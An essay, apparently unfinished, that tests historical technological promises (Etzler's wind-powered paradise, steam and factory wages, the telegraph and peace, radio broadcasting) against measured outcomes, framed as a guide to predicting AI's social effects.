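# What past technological utopianism predicts about the social effects of advanced AI

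## What technological utopianism is and how its promises can be checked

Technological utopianism is the belief that a new technology will, largely by itself, bring about a much better society. Promoters of steam power, the telegraph, electricity, broadcasting, atomic energy, computers and the internet all expressed it, and some developers of artificial intelligence express it now. The older technologies have been in use long enough for historians and economists to measure much of what followed. Their findings let us compare the promises with the results, and then ask how useful the record is for predicting the effects of AI.

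The standard study of technological utopianism is the historian Howard Segal's *Technological Utopianism in American Culture* (1985), which covers twenty-five American writers who published between 1883 and 1933. Each wrote at least one work that presented technology as the means to an ideal society and gave a blueprint for that society. The best known is Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward*; most of the others are forgotten. The writers imagined a future much like the America they knew, with more of everything. They meant their books as accurate predictions, so their claims can be checked against what happened. One reviewer, quoted on Syracuse University Press's page for Segal's book, took him to conclude that Americans had built the outward parts of these utopias here and there, but without the selflessness and social cohesion the writers expected to come with them.

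Ordinary optimism about technology is narrower than technological utopianism. An engineer who expects stronger cable to allow longer bridges is an optimist, and becomes a technological utopian only if they expect the bridges to end poverty. Technological determinism is a separate belief that technology shapes society along a fixed path, whatever people and institutions choose. It does not imply that the path is good or bad, so a determinist may believe either that machines must ruin the working class or that they must free it.

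Some technologies can support broader utopian promises than others. In a 1995 paper, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave three criteria for what they called a general-purpose technology: industries across most of the economy use it, it keeps improving long after its introduction, and it makes invention more productive in the industries that use it. Better electric motors, for example, lead engineers in other industries to design new machines around them. Promises about such a technology are hard to keep because much of the benefit depends on inventions and investments by other people, often decades later. The diffusion lag is the time between a technology's first practical use and its widespread, productive use.

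### Four questions

A promoter's claim usually bundles together several things that can succeed or fail separately. Four questions pull them apart.

1. Did the capability arrive? A capability forecast is a prediction of what a technology will be able to do, such as carry a message across an ocean in minutes.
2. Did the promised benefit arrive, when, and for whom? A social promise is a public claim that a technology will bring a stated good to society, such as peace, leisure or higher wages. Benefit capture means how much of that good arrived, how soon, and which groups received it.
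3. Which harms came, and who had foreseen them? Harm anticipation covers whether anyone predicted a harm before it became widespread, and whether anyone acted on the prediction. Warnings can fail too. A false alarm is a warning that later evidence shows to have been wrong.
4. Which institutional choice changed the result? The term means a decision about ownership, law, regulation, subsidy or bargaining power that affects what a technology does to people. Answering usually takes a comparison between places or periods that had the same technology under different rules. Where the results differ, strict determinism is in trouble.

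### A paradise within ten years

In *The Paradise within the Reach of All Men, without Labour*, published in Pittsburgh in 1833, John Adolphus Etzler wrote, "I promise to show the means for creating a paradise within ten years." He described palaces, floating islands with gardens, and everything desirable in superabundance, without labour or pay. Some of this can be checked because, unlike most utopians, he also gave quantities, costs and a constitution, and his followers later built a machine.

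Etzler based his claims about capability on the energy available from wind. A sailing ship with about 5,000 square feet facing the wind could keep up with a steamboat of the same size and fifty horsepower, so he estimated that the wind supplied one horsepower per 100 square feet. A line of sails a mile long and 200 feet high would then yield 10,000 horsepower. He counted a horse as ten men and doubled the figure because men rest about half the time, so each line would do the work of 200,000 men. One such line for each of the earth's 200 million square miles, oceans included, would do the work of 40 trillion men, or 80,000 times the labour of everyone alive.

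Etzler's starting figure was sensible. A steady wind of seven metres per second carries about 2.6 horsepower through 100 square feet, and a modern turbine might turn 40 per cent of that into useful work, which is close to his figure of one horsepower. He also saw that wind is irregular, and proposed to pump water up to a pond while it blew and let the water fall onto a wheel later, a method engineers now call pumped storage. Several of his forecasts about speed came true, though by other means. He expected vehicles to cover 1,000 miles a day at forty miles an hour, and locomotives could reach forty miles an hour by the mid-1840s. He expected passengers to get from America to Europe in three or four days, which ocean liners managed in the late 1930s.

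Etzler did not have the machine. He offered to explain the details once an association had at least $200,000 pledged, so investors would have had to commit before seeing the design.

*The Great Delusion* (2008), Steven Stoll's history of Etzler and his followers, describes the eventual trial of the Satellite, an all-purpose farming machine, near Oxford on 22 September 1845. Etzler had designed an iron frame nearly forty feet long, which ropes would drag in a spiral around a pivot, using power from twelve windmills and a reservoir. The mechanic in charge built a smaller version, four feet by twenty, and drove it from a steam carriage, so the trial did not test the free power of nature, which was the whole basis of Etzler's promise. The machine moved at under three miles an hour and ploughed eighty acres in three days.

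The benefit depended on a financial plan. Etzler estimated that a first establishment, for 3,000 or 4,000 people, would cost $200,000 to $300,000, which he hoped to raise in shares of $20 or $50. He predicted that in the second year one man with the machinery would do the work of a thousand, worth $200,000. The machinery would also make nine copies of itself a year, so there would be ten establishments in the third year, a hundred in the fourth and a thousand in the fifth. Revenue would then be $200 million, or a thousand dollars for every dollar invested. At that pace, the establishments would cover the world in another five years.

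The calculation depends on tenfold growth every year and constant prices. But a thousand establishments would have done the work of a million men in a country of about thirteen million people, and Etzler explained elsewhere in the book that goods which take no labour and are not scarce have no price. Machines that made wealth "as cheap as water" could hardly have kept earning fortunes from its sale. Nobody received any of the benefit, within ten years or later.

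Etzler was more candid about harms than many promoters. He wrote that a few men with one machine could supply thousands of families, so if private individuals owned it, the price of labour would "sink almost to nothing" and violence would follow. He told Congress that the same powers could serve as weapons, and that whichever of America and Europe moved first would rule the other. His machines never worked well enough to cause either harm, but people who believed him did suffer. He had assured his readers that he asked of them "no sacrifice, no trust, no risk." His British followers formed the Tropical Emigration Society and sent settlers to Venezuela, where they expected the Satellite to work the land. The settlement collapsed in 1846, after disease and hunger had killed some of the emigrants. Kirkus Reviews (2008), in a notice of Stoll's book, described the outcome as "only destitution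 and death."

The institutional choice Etzler cared about was ownership. He petitioned Congress to appoint a committee on his proposals, and in case the government declined, he drafted rules for an association open to anyone who bought a share. Members would vote, and profits would be divided in proportion to shares held. Inventors, presumably including Etzler, would receive a tenth of the gains from their inventions for ten years and a twentieth forever after. He told President Andrew Jackson that a revolution in the human condition was unavoidable, but he was not a strict determinist, because he thought its effect on workers would depend on who owned the machines. Stoll wrote in Rorotoko (2008), a site where authors discuss their books, that Etzler expected the change to come without social conflict because enough new wealth would remove the need to redistribute the old. That expectation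 was the utopian part of his thinking, and no working machine ever tested it.

### Thoreau's objections

Henry David Thoreau reviewed Etzler's book in *Paradise (to be) Regained*, published in the *United States Magazine, and Democratic Review* in November 1843, according to Digital Thoreau's *A Note on the Text*. He mocked Etzler at length but also checked his calculations.

He began with the wind. He suspected that a loaded wagon with a sail ten feet square would not travel as far in a year as a horse would have drawn it. The sail's area is 100 square feet, which Etzler had equated with one horse. The objection is funny but weak, since a sail on a wagon is a poor way to collect the available power. His objection about the waves was stronger. Etzler had used averages for the wind and the tides but the extreme height for the waves, and so made the waves a hundred times as powerful as the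 wind. Since the wind raises the waves, they cannot hold more energy in total than it gives them.

Thoreau also noticed that much of the argument rested on a document he had not seen. Etzler referred readers to a sequel, the *Mechanical System*, for an account of the machines. Thoreau could not find out whether it existed, though Etzler had published a work under that title in 1841. The ten years had gone by with "no signs of Eden yet," because there was no money to begin.

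Thoreau's deeper complaint was that getting people to apply themselves to the work would be "infinitely harder" than building the machinery, and might stretch Etzler's ten years to ten thousand. He thought that moral reform had to come first, and that Etzler aimed at nothing higher than comfort. *Thoreau's Paradise To Be Regained*, in Philosophy Now, connects this complaint with a common criticism of utopias, that they describe an ideal society without explaining how to reach it. The complaint applies more widely than Thoreau's other points because it holds even where the engineering is sound.

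Thoreau was right about Etzler's timetable but badly wrong about what machines could do. He declared that no really important work could be made easier by co-operation or machinery, which was already false in 1843. Stoll cites an 1814 estimate by the industrial promoter Tench Coxe that 100,000 Americans with British machinery could spin as much cotton as eight million could by hand. Coxe had reason to exaggerate, but even a much smaller ratio would disprove Thoreau's claim.

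### Remembered quotations and missing dates

Etzler is such a good example to use against technological promises that he should be used with some caution. He sailed to America in 1831 as joint leader of a party of German emigrants with John Roebling, an engineer from the same town, who quarrelled with him before the ship docked. *A Counterfeit Utopia* (Antoni, 2013) recounts that Roebling went on to develop an improved wire rope and use it in the Brooklyn Bridge. The two men's careers would lead a historian to opposite conclusions about whether engineers deliver what they promise, but Etzler's predictions are the ones that get quoted.

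People tend to remember a prediction because it was badly wrong, surprisingly right, or made by someone who became famous. They forget dull forecasts whether or not they came true. A collection of famous quotations therefore cannot show how often promoters were right, and it is a poor guide to what most people expected at the time. For example, Antoni describes the Americans whom Etzler lectured as people of modest ambitions, and Stoll reports that some of the crowd at the Oxford trial said they would rather have seen a good fight.

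Segal's study has a similar limit. In *Communications*, an exchange of letters in the *New England Quarterly*, Segal and Stuart Levine, who had reviewed the study, argued over how much its twenty-five writers could prove. Segal held that their books expressed views common among Americans of the period, and that he had grouped them because they agreed in important respects. Levine replied that the study showed readers too little of the texts to judge some of its conclusions. Levine's complaint seems fair. The selection is also a problem, because twenty-five books chosen for their similarity can establish what technological utopianism was, but not how many people believed it. To find that out, a researcher has to choose a source in advance and take every forecast in it, as in systematic scoring of forecasts.

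Nobody can score a promise without a date or a measure. Etzler promised paradise in ten years, but the edition that Thoreau reviewed counted them from the first year of an association formed to build the machinery, and no association raised the money for the scheme as he had laid it out. Strictly, then, his deadline never arrived. He had also said in advance that if paradise failed to arrive, only "ignorance, prejudice, and dull adherence to custom" could be to blame. It is fairer to mark such a promise "unscorable" than to count it as a failure, which would give sceptics credit they have not earned. His forecast of 1,000 miles in a day, however, can be checked by measuring distance and time.

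The Satellite trial had the same problem. Nobody disputed the figure of eighty acres, but members of the society argued for years over whether the machine had succeeded, and Conrad Stollmeyer, Etzler's partner, declared that it had. They could have agreed beforehand on a standard drawn from Etzler's own promises. He had promised poor people 20,000-acre gardens that three or four men could cultivate, and at the speed of the Oxford trial, one machine would have needed 750 days to plough one such garden once.

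## Steam power and the factory, 1780 to 1870

Unlike Etzler, the promoters of steam and the factory had working machines to show investors. In 1769, James Watt patented his improved steam engine and Richard Arkwright patented a water-powered frame for spinning cotton. Over the following century, most British textile work moved from cottages into mills. The machines raised output, but historians still dispute how much of the gain reached the workers, and how soon.

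### The promises made to workers

In *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835), the Scottish chemist Andrew Ure wrote that a steam-driven loom left its attendant almost nothing to do and gave him "good, unfailing wages, besides a healthy workshop gratis." The weaver who still worked at home, he wrote, earned little and lost his health in a damp hovel. Ure called the aim of scientific improvement in manufactures philanthropic, but elsewhere in the book he wrote that its constant aim was to replace human labour altogether, or to make it cheaper by employing women and children in place of men. He cited a mill owner near Stockport who expected to save £50 a week by doing without nearly forty male spinners. Ure also argued that steam would create work for miners, engineers and sailors, though that helped a Stockport spinner only if he could get one of those jobs. A reviewer in The Spectator in July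 1835 found Ure's opinions "rather one-sided."

Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed early calculating machines, made a more careful argument in 1832. He argued that machinery lowers prices, that lower prices raise demand, and that the extra demand soon creates work for many, and sometimes all, of the displaced workers. He also expected considerable suffering at first, because the new jobs often needed different skills. Babbage admitted that nobody had collected the figures needed to settle the question, but he had a count from 65 factories in Stockport. The number of hand-loom weavers there fell from 2,800 to 800 between 1822 and 1832, while total employment in weaving rose by about a fifth. Many of the new jobs went to women and teenagers.

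### Ricardo's reversal

David Ricardo, the most influential economist of the period, was at first optimistic about machinery. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he told the House of Commons on 16 December 1819 that machinery "did not lessen the demand for labour." He later explained his reasoning. If a machine quadrupled the output of stockings and people wanted only twice as many, some stocking-makers would lose their jobs. But their employer would still have the capital that had paid them, and would use it to hire workers to make something else. Wages would hold steady while goods became cheaper, so everyone would gain.

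Ricardo withdrew this argument in 1821, in a chapter added to the third edition of his main work, *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He imagined a capitalist with £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 for the year's wages. The workers produce food and other necessaries worth £15,000, which replaces the wages and leaves a profit of £2,000. The next year the capitalist sets half the men to building a machine. He ends that year with a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 of necessaries. After taking his usual £2,000 profit, he has £5,500 left for wages.

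The capitalist still owns £20,000 of capital and, with the machine's help, still makes £2,000 a year, but he can now employ fewer than half as many people. Ricardo thought he had been wrong to assume that whenever the income of owners rose, the country's total output must rise too. Employment depended on total output, which could fall while profits held up. He concluded that the workers' belief that machinery often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error."

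Ricardo qualified his retraction. He had assumed a sudden invention to make the principle clear, but he thought real machines were introduced gradually and that owners paid for them mostly out of new savings. He also expected cheaper goods to let owners save more and eventually hire more workers. He opposed discouraging machinery because owners would then move their capital abroad, eliminating all the jobs it supported at home.

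The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, attribute Ricardo's change of view mainly to events. He had rejected a similar argument from the writer John Barton in 1817. He entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on a committee on poor relief while hand-loom weavers were protesting about their pay. This explanation is plausible, but Ricardo still assured the Commons that machinery was harmless four months after the Peterloo Massacre, when cavalry charged a huge reform meeting in Manchester. Ricardo's chapter also contains no evidence about weavers, and its reasoning resembles Barton's.

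Not all economists followed Ricardo. In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), Nassau Senior accepted only two cases in which machinery could lower the general rate of wages, one of them Ricardo's. That same year, J. R. McCulloch still held that better machines usually increased the demand for labour.

### Did wages keep up with output?

Friedrich Engels, who worked in his family's Manchester cotton business, wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. The economic historian Robert Allen concluded in *Engels' pause* (2009) that Engels had described the previous decades fairly well. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent, but real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 per cent. Profits rose from about 20 per cent of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40 per cent in the middle of the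 nineteenth. Workers did much better between 1840 and 1900, when output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

Allen explains both periods by the supply of capital. The new methods needed mills and machines, and a growing urban workforce needed houses. Workers on average saved nothing, so the money had to come from profits and rents. Profits rose until the people receiving them had saved enough to equip the whole workforce, and from then on wages grew with productivity. Allen built a model of this using the division of income in 1770 and 1860, and it reproduced the timing of the changes in between. He also claims that wages could not have kept pace with productivity in the first period, because income had to shift towards the people who would invest it. That conclusion depends on the assumption that nobody else could have done the saving.

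Nicholas Crafts repeated the comparison using newer estimates of national output in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020). The table's figures for Crafts are changes between 1780 and 1840, calculated from the levels he gives for each decade.

 

| Measure | Allen | Crafts |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker, 1780–1840 | +46% | +38% |
| Wages against the prices workers paid, 1780–1840 | +12% | +21% |
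| Wages against the prices of all British output, 1780–1840 | not calculated | +44% |
| Labour's share of national income, 1800 | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| Labour's share of national income, 1840 | 49.0% | 59.2% |

Crafts also finds that profits rose from 17 per cent of national income in 1770 to 31 per cent in 1860, but mostly at the expense of landlords, whose share fell from 22 per cent to under 9. In his account, workers gained slowly because there was little growth to share. Textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13 per cent of workers even in 1851, and early steam engines burned too much coal to be worth using in most trades. Steam added about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830, and 0.41 points a year between 1850 and 1870. The larger gain came nearly a century after Watt's patent, a longer delay than electricity's.

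### How the choice of prices changes the answer

Historians broadly agree on how much money workers earned. They disagree about which prices to use in working out what those earnings could buy, which involves two separate choices.

The first choice, which prices to divide money wages by, depends on the question. To find out what workers could buy, a historian divides wages by the cost of bread, rent, beer, clothing and the other things they bought. To find labour's share of national income, the historian instead uses the average price of everything the country produced, because the share is the total wage bill divided by the value of output. The two methods give different results because prices did not all move together. Manufactured goods such as cotton cloth became much cheaper, but Britain exported a great deal of cloth, and workers spent most of their money on food.

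By Crafts's own figures, output per worker rose by 26 per cent from 1800 to 1840. Wages rose by 34 per cent when measured against the price of output, which raises labour's share from 55.8 to 59.2 per cent. Measured against the cost of living, they rose by only 16 per cent, and labour's share would appear to fall to about 51 per cent, close to Allen's figure.

Crafts has the stronger case on this point. When Allen checked his result against figures in current prices, labour's share also fell, from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. But Crafts cites Allen's own later work, based on tables of families and their incomes, which puts the share at 56.6 per cent in both 1798 and 1846.

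The second choice is how to measure the cost of living. Between 1815 and 1851 real wages rose by 51 per cent according to the economic historian Gregory Clark, but by only 21 per cent according to Charles Feinstein, whose series Allen adapted. Much of the difference comes from bread. Clark at first gave bread a smaller share of the family budget than Feinstein gave bread and flour. He also estimated its price from the price of wheat, because he suspected that loaves had got worse. In *Pessimism Preserved* (2007), Allen combined what he judged the best parts of both indices and got a result close to Feinstein's. Acemoglu and Johnson side with Allen because he used recorded prices for a loaf whose quality the law defined. Recorded prices seem better evidence than inferred ones. Allen also found a pause when he used Clark's index, though a milder one.

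On present evidence, workers' living standards lagged behind output for about two generations, while their share of national income probably fell little, if at all.

Population growth explains part of the lag. It rose from 0.36 per cent a year between 1700 and 1770 to 1.13 per cent between 1770 and 1820. Crafts estimates that growth that fast would have cut real wages by about a quarter in the earlier economy. Instead they rose by about 12 per cent, so the new industries may have prevented a fall. When Allen removed population growth from his model, wages kept up with output. But population growth cannot be the whole explanation, because it was just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising steadily.

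### The hand-loom weavers

Machinery first enriched the weavers and then destroyed their trade, which national averages don't show. Acemoglu and Johnson report that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, 2,000 hours in 1780 and 300 hours by about 1795. Cheap yarn raised demand for weavers, almost all of whom still worked by hand. Weaving was easy to learn and families could do it at home, so many former spinners took it up. In the best years, up to about 1800, a weaver could earn 40 shillings for four days' work. Rioters had attacked spinning machines in 1779, but the protests stopped as the growing trade absorbed displaced workers.

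Hand-loom weavers earned an average of 240 pence (20 shillings) a week in 1806, 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. After paying for loom repairs and rent, a family of six near Colne in Lancashire had almost 47 shillings a week left in 1814 and less than 8 shillings in 1833.

Acemoglu and Johnson, like many historians, connect this collapse with the power loom. The connection is strong for the years after 1820, but the earlier fall needs another cause. Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813 and about 14,000 in 1820, compared with 240,000 hand-loom weavers. Babbage estimated that one power loom did the work of three hand-looms. By that estimate, power looms provided about 15 per cent of weaving capacity in 1820, when weavers had already lost more than half their pay. Overcrowding is a likelier cause, since the number of hand-loom weavers grew by 56,000 between 1806 and 1820 even as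 their earnings fell. Ricardo pointed out in his chapter on machinery that the end of a war also lowers wages, because soldiers and sailors return to look for work, and Britain's war with France had ended in 1815.

The power loom then removed any chance of recovery. There were at least 100,000 of them by 1833. Some weavers stayed at home because they hated factory discipline, but the mills could not have employed every weaver. Cotton factories added only 36,000 workers between 1806 and 1820, and their owners preferred to hire women and children. About 213,000 people were still weaving by hand in 1833, and 40,000 in 1850.

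Factory workers did not share in the boom either. Their average pay was 121 pence a week in 1806 and 124 pence in 1820, and its buying power rose little before about 1850. Ure fairly called those wages "unfailing", but they were "good" mainly compared with the earnings of weavers whom the power loom had helped to impoverish.

### When automation raises wages

Acemoglu and Johnson use the weavers to explain why higher productivity does not always raise pay. Employers hire based on what one more worker would add to output, rather than what the average worker produces. If ten power looms need five attendants, output per attendant is very high, but a sixth attendant would add almost nothing. A machine that takes over a task can therefore raise average output per worker while reducing the demand for labour.

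Wages can still rise if the machine leads to enough hiring elsewhere. Mechanical spinning raised weavers' wages in this way. The power loom did not help any group on the same scale, because spinning already used machines and clothing was too small a part of family spending for cheaper cloth to create much demand for other goods. New kinds of work have a stronger effect on wages. The railways created many new occupations from the 1830s, and later factories needed designers, repairers and clerks. Crafts reports that the share of families in lower-middle-class occupations rose from 8.6 per cent in 1798 to 15.4 per cent in 1846, so some of this growth had begun before mid-century.

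Acemoglu and Johnson add the political condition that workers must be able to bargain for a share of the gain. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and the law restricted unions while employers co-operated freely. The evidence for this condition is weaker. By Crafts's figures, real wages grew by about 1 per cent a year between 1830 and 1860, before most working men could vote or unions had secure legal standing. Bargaining rights may have helped to sustain the rise, but they can hardly have started it. A union also could not have protected hand-loom weavers' piece rates for long against cheaper machine-made cloth.

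Acemoglu and Johnson disagree with Allen about how much choice people had. They regard the direction of invention and the harshness of the factories as choices, while Allen's model produces the pause in wage growth from technology, saving and population alone. The claim that people had a choice is easier to test on working conditions than on wages, because Parliament changed the rules for factories while the machines stayed much the same.

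### Harms, warnings and the Factory Acts

Wage figures leave out hours, illness and the loss of control over one's day. Weavers working at home had once decided when to work. Those still in the trade in the 1830s worked fourteen to sixteen hours a day, six days a week, and mill workers worked the hours their employers set. Manchester's population quadrupled between 1801 and 1851, and Acemoglu and Johnson cite a part of the city where 33 privies served 7,095 people. Cholera and typhoid spread through such districts, and any workers who had a healthy workshop were still exposed at home.

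Doctors foresaw some of this early. In 1796 the Manchester physician Thomas Percival and the local board of health warned that fever spread easily in large cotton mills and that night work and long days harmed children. They asked for legislation, and Parliament responded in 1802 by limiting apprentices in textile mills to twelve hours of work a day. In 1819 it barred children under nine from cotton mills, but neither law provided professional inspectors. In 1832 the MP Michael Sadler published a report on the abuse of factory children (Encyclopedia.com, *Ure, Andrew*).

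The Factory Act of 1833 created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for the whole country. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* calls it arguably one of the first enforceable laws of its kind in the world. As Engels explained in the chapter *Single Branches of Industry*, factory law covered only mills that spun or wove textiles by water or steam power. Parliament set a ten-hour day for women and teenagers in those mills in 1847 and extended regulation to most other factories in 1867. Inspection, the ten-hour day and wider coverage came 37, 51 and 71 years after the warning of 1796.

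Other remedies were just as slow. Parliament banned trade unions in 1799 and 1800, lifted the ban in 1824, restricted unions again a year later and gave them secure legal status only in 1871. The reformer Edwin Chadwick published his survey of urban sanitation in 1842. An 1848 act allowed most towns to set up boards of health but didn't require them to, and general duties to provide drainage and clean water came only in 1875.

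The ten-hour law is good evidence against strict determinism, since the same kinds of steam-driven looms ran under both the longer and the shorter day. Employment in cotton factories rose from 277,000 in 1847 to 379,000 in 1856, contrary to Senior's warning in 1837 that a shorter day would ruin the industry. He had argued that a cotton mill earned its entire net profit in the last hour of the day.

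Some of the gloomiest predictions about workers also failed. Ricardo and Thomas Malthus had expected population growth to hold wages near subsistence, and Karl Marx expected machinery to keep them low. Real wages more than doubled between 1840 and 1900, but this came too late to help most of the people who had been handloom weavers in 1820.

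## The telegraph, radio and television, 1844 to 1970

Promoters of steam mostly promised workers better wages and health, while promoters of the telegraph promised peace. Samuel Morse opened a government-funded line between Washington and Baltimore in 1844, and by 1847 one enthusiast, quoted in *The Telegraph in Nineteenth-Century America*, saw the invention as "producing Harmony among Men and Nations." Promoters of radio and television repeated the promise of peace and added that broadcasting would educate everyone. Both promises depend on the idea that people fight, or choose badly, mainly because they lack information. Where that was true, the new technologies did much of what their promoters had hoped.

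### The Atlantic cable

In 1857, ships were preparing to lay the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic. The Earl of Carlisle, the Queen's representative in Ireland, asked what excuse there could be for war when a full explanation could cross the ocean faster than a sunbeam. Bektaş (2011), in *Futurism, Universalism, and the Moral Agency of the Electric Telegraph*, points out that Carlisle treated wars as misunderstandings that quicker messages could correct.

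Some history supported Carlisle. In June 1812 the United States declared war on Britain two days after the British government announced that it would suspend the trade restrictions Americans most resented. In January 1815 the two armies fought at New Orleans, fifteen days after their diplomats signed a peace treaty in Europe. A cable might have prevented the battle, and possibly the war.

The first two attempts to lay the Atlantic cable failed. On 5 August 1858 Cyrus Field, the American businessman behind the project, telegraphed from Newfoundland that the third had succeeded. New York celebrated for weeks. According to *The Origins of International Agreements and Global Media*, President James Buchanan told Queen Victoria that he hoped the cable would be "a bond of perpetual peace and friendship" and suggested that all nations declare it forever neutral, even in wartime. The London *Times*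 wrote that it had "half undone the Declaration of 1776", according to The Globalist's *Electrifying America* (2001), an extract from Tom Standage's history of the telegraph.

The Queen's 98-word greeting to Buchanan took more than sixteen hours to send. The cable got steadily worse and stopped working on 1 September, after carrying a few hundred messages. The British government used one of them to cancel the voyage of two regiments from Canada, which saved it about £50,000, so the cable's most valuable use that summer was military. The *Boston Courier* asked whether the whole thing had been a humbug.

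The fifth attempt, in July 1866, produced a lasting transatlantic connection. By 1887, according to the cable entrepreneur John Pender, there were 115,000 miles of submarine cable. The forecast of what the technology could do was right, but eight years early. Many of the people who promised social benefits were selling cables or newspapers, but Bektaş also found believers with nothing to gain, such as the bishop Edward Copleston, who could hardly sleep after seeing a demonstration in 1840.

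### The price of cotton

Two days after the transatlantic telegraph cable opened in 1866, the *New York Evening Post* predicted that it would "tend to equalize prices" between America and Europe. This forecast was specific enough to test, and Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, tested it for cotton, which made up more than half of American exports.

Steinwender's study is a natural experiment, which uses an accident of history or geography to compare similar people or markets with and without a technology. The accident here was when the cable started working, because after nearly ten years of failures nobody could have known which week that would be. She collected daily cotton prices from New York and Liverpool newspapers for a year on either side of that date, 604 working days in all.

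A merchant who bought cotton in New York had to guess what it would fetch in Liverpool when the ship arrived. Before the transatlantic telegraph cable, his latest news of Liverpool prices was about ten days old, and afterwards it was little more than one day old. The average gap between the two cities' prices fell by 35 per cent, from 2.56 to 1.65 pence a pound, and its variance fell by 93 per cent. Average daily shipments from New York to Liverpool rose from 460 bales to 632.

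The American Civil War had ended only three months before Steinwender's data begin, so a recovering cotton trade could have caused some of the fall in the price gap. The fall hardly changed when she allowed for shipping costs and the supply of cotton reaching New York. Her best evidence is that prices in the two cities moved further apart when bad weather delayed the mail ships in the year before the cable, and when the cable broke down in the year after it.

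Steinwender estimates that the cable's benefit equalled 8 per cent of the annual value of American cotton exports. About three-quarters of that came from better timing, because merchants could send more cotton in the weeks when the mills wanted it. She did not estimate how the benefit was divided among growers, merchants and mills. At first few others could have used the cable directly, since a message cost at least £20.

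### Telegrams and war

Cotton merchants used the cable to learn true prices, but governments in a quarrel may want something other than the truth. In July 1870 the Prussian chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, shortened a telegram about his king's meeting with the French ambassador so that it read like an insult, and gave it to the newspapers. France declared war within a week.

The fairest test of Carlisle's theory came in 1914. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia by telegram on 28 July. Over the next few days the German Kaiser and the Russian Tsar, who were cousins, exchanged friendly telegrams in English about how to avoid fighting each other. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August. Four days later a British ship cut Germany's Atlantic cables, contrary to Buchanan's hope that such cables would be neutral.

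Slow communication had sometimes helped to avoid war. In November 1861 an American warship took two Confederate envoys off a British mail steamer, and both countries talked of war. No transatlantic cable was working and letters took around two weeks each way, which gave British ministers time to soften their demands and Abraham Lincoln's government time to release the men. The claim that the telegraph would end war was wrong, but Bektaş concludes that it is hard to tell whether electric communication hastened wars or delayed them, and that each conflict has to be judged separately. That seems right, since slow news did harm in 1812 and good in 1861.

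Some promoters mistook a conflict over power for one over information. In 1887 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, told a meeting of telegraph engineers that Dublin could now send its grievances to London at 462 words a minute. He said this showed the "utter scientific absurdity" of wanting a separate Irish parliament. But Irish nationalists wanted to make the decisions themselves, and had never complained about slow communication with London. Most of Ireland left the United Kingdom in 1922.

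The Ottoman Empire is Bektaş's best example of the same telegraph network serving opposite purposes. Sultan Abdülhamid II had a telegraph office in his palace, where he received reports from his spies, and he could dismiss a distant governor almost at once. The Young Turks, who ended his reign in 1909, organised over the same network. Talat Pasha, one of their leaders, had started as a telegraph clerk. Bektaş writes that Ottoman officials are believed to have used coded telegrams in 1915 to order the deportation and killing of Armenians.

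The telegraph did make governments co-operate, but only on the telegraph itself. Twenty European states founded the International Telegraph Union in 1865 to agree on common rules and charges for cross-border messages.

### Who owned the wires

Britain and the United States made opposite choices about telegraph ownership. Western Union bought its two largest American rivals in 1866 and carried most of the country's telegrams for the rest of the century. In 1870 the British Post Office took over all the inland telegraph companies.

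The Post Office replaced charges based on distance with a flat rate of one shilling for twenty words, and opened offices in places the companies had ignored. Traffic roughly tripled in about six years. Western Union's average charge in the late 1860s was around a dollar, about four times the British rate, although American messages usually travelled much further. The average had fallen to around thirty cents by the 1890s. Businesses provided most of Western Union's traffic. Reformers in Congress repeatedly tried and failed to create a postal telegraph like Britain's.

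The British government paid around £10 million for the telegraph companies, several times the original estimate, and Parliament then set charges so low that the service lost money. Taxpayers who never sent a telegram helped pay for those who did, including newspapers, which got a special low rate. Public ownership brought wider use sooner, although private monopoly also brought charges down, but more slowly. Neither form of ownership had any visible effect on whether the country went to war.

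### Radio under two sets of rules

In 1912 Guglielmo Marconi, the leading developer of wireless telegraphy, told an American magazine that the wireless era would make war impossible "because it will make war ridiculous." His company had been supplying the Royal Navy since 1900, and Japanese scouts had used wireless to report the Russian fleet's approach before the battle of Tsushima in 1905. The First World War began two years after he spoke, but similar predictions continued after it. Henry Ford wrote in 1929 that films, aeroplanes and radio would soon bring the world to "a complete understanding", and that a United States of the World would surely follow.

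By then radio had become a mass medium. Britain and the United States used much the same equipment but organised broadcasting very differently. The British Post Office licensed a single national broadcaster in 1922, and in 1927 a public corporation, the BBC, replaced it. Listeners paid for it through a ten-shilling annual licence, and it carried no advertising. John Reith, its first head, wanted radio to educate as well as entertain, and regular broadcasts to schools had begun in 1924.

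Most American radio stations were private and came to depend on selling airtime to advertisers. Herbert Hoover, who oversaw radio as commerce secretary, said in 1922 that it was inconceivable to let so great a possibility for service be "drowned in advertising chatter." Ten years later, advertisers were paying for most of the popular programmes.

Many American colleges hoped to run what enthusiasts called a "university of the air". Educational institutions obtained about 200 broadcasting licences between 1921 and 1936, but had only about 40 left by the end of that period. Some ran out of money. Others lost their audience when the federal regulator moved them to poor frequencies or to daytime hours, when most working adults could not listen. In 1934 two senators proposed reserving a quarter of all broadcasting capacity for non-profit stations, but the Senate rejected the idea 42 to 23.

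Radio spread quickly under both systems, reaching about three-quarters of British households and more than four-fifths of American ones by 1940. The BBC gave more time to talks, school lessons and serious music than American stations did. On Sundays, when Reith allowed little else, many of its listeners tuned to Radio Luxembourg for dance bands. The BBC was also not fully independent. During the General Strike of 1926, it kept Ramsay MacDonald, the Labour leader, off the air. The rules clearly changed what people heard, but the two countries differed in too many other ways for anyone to say which system left people better informed.

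### What radio did to politics

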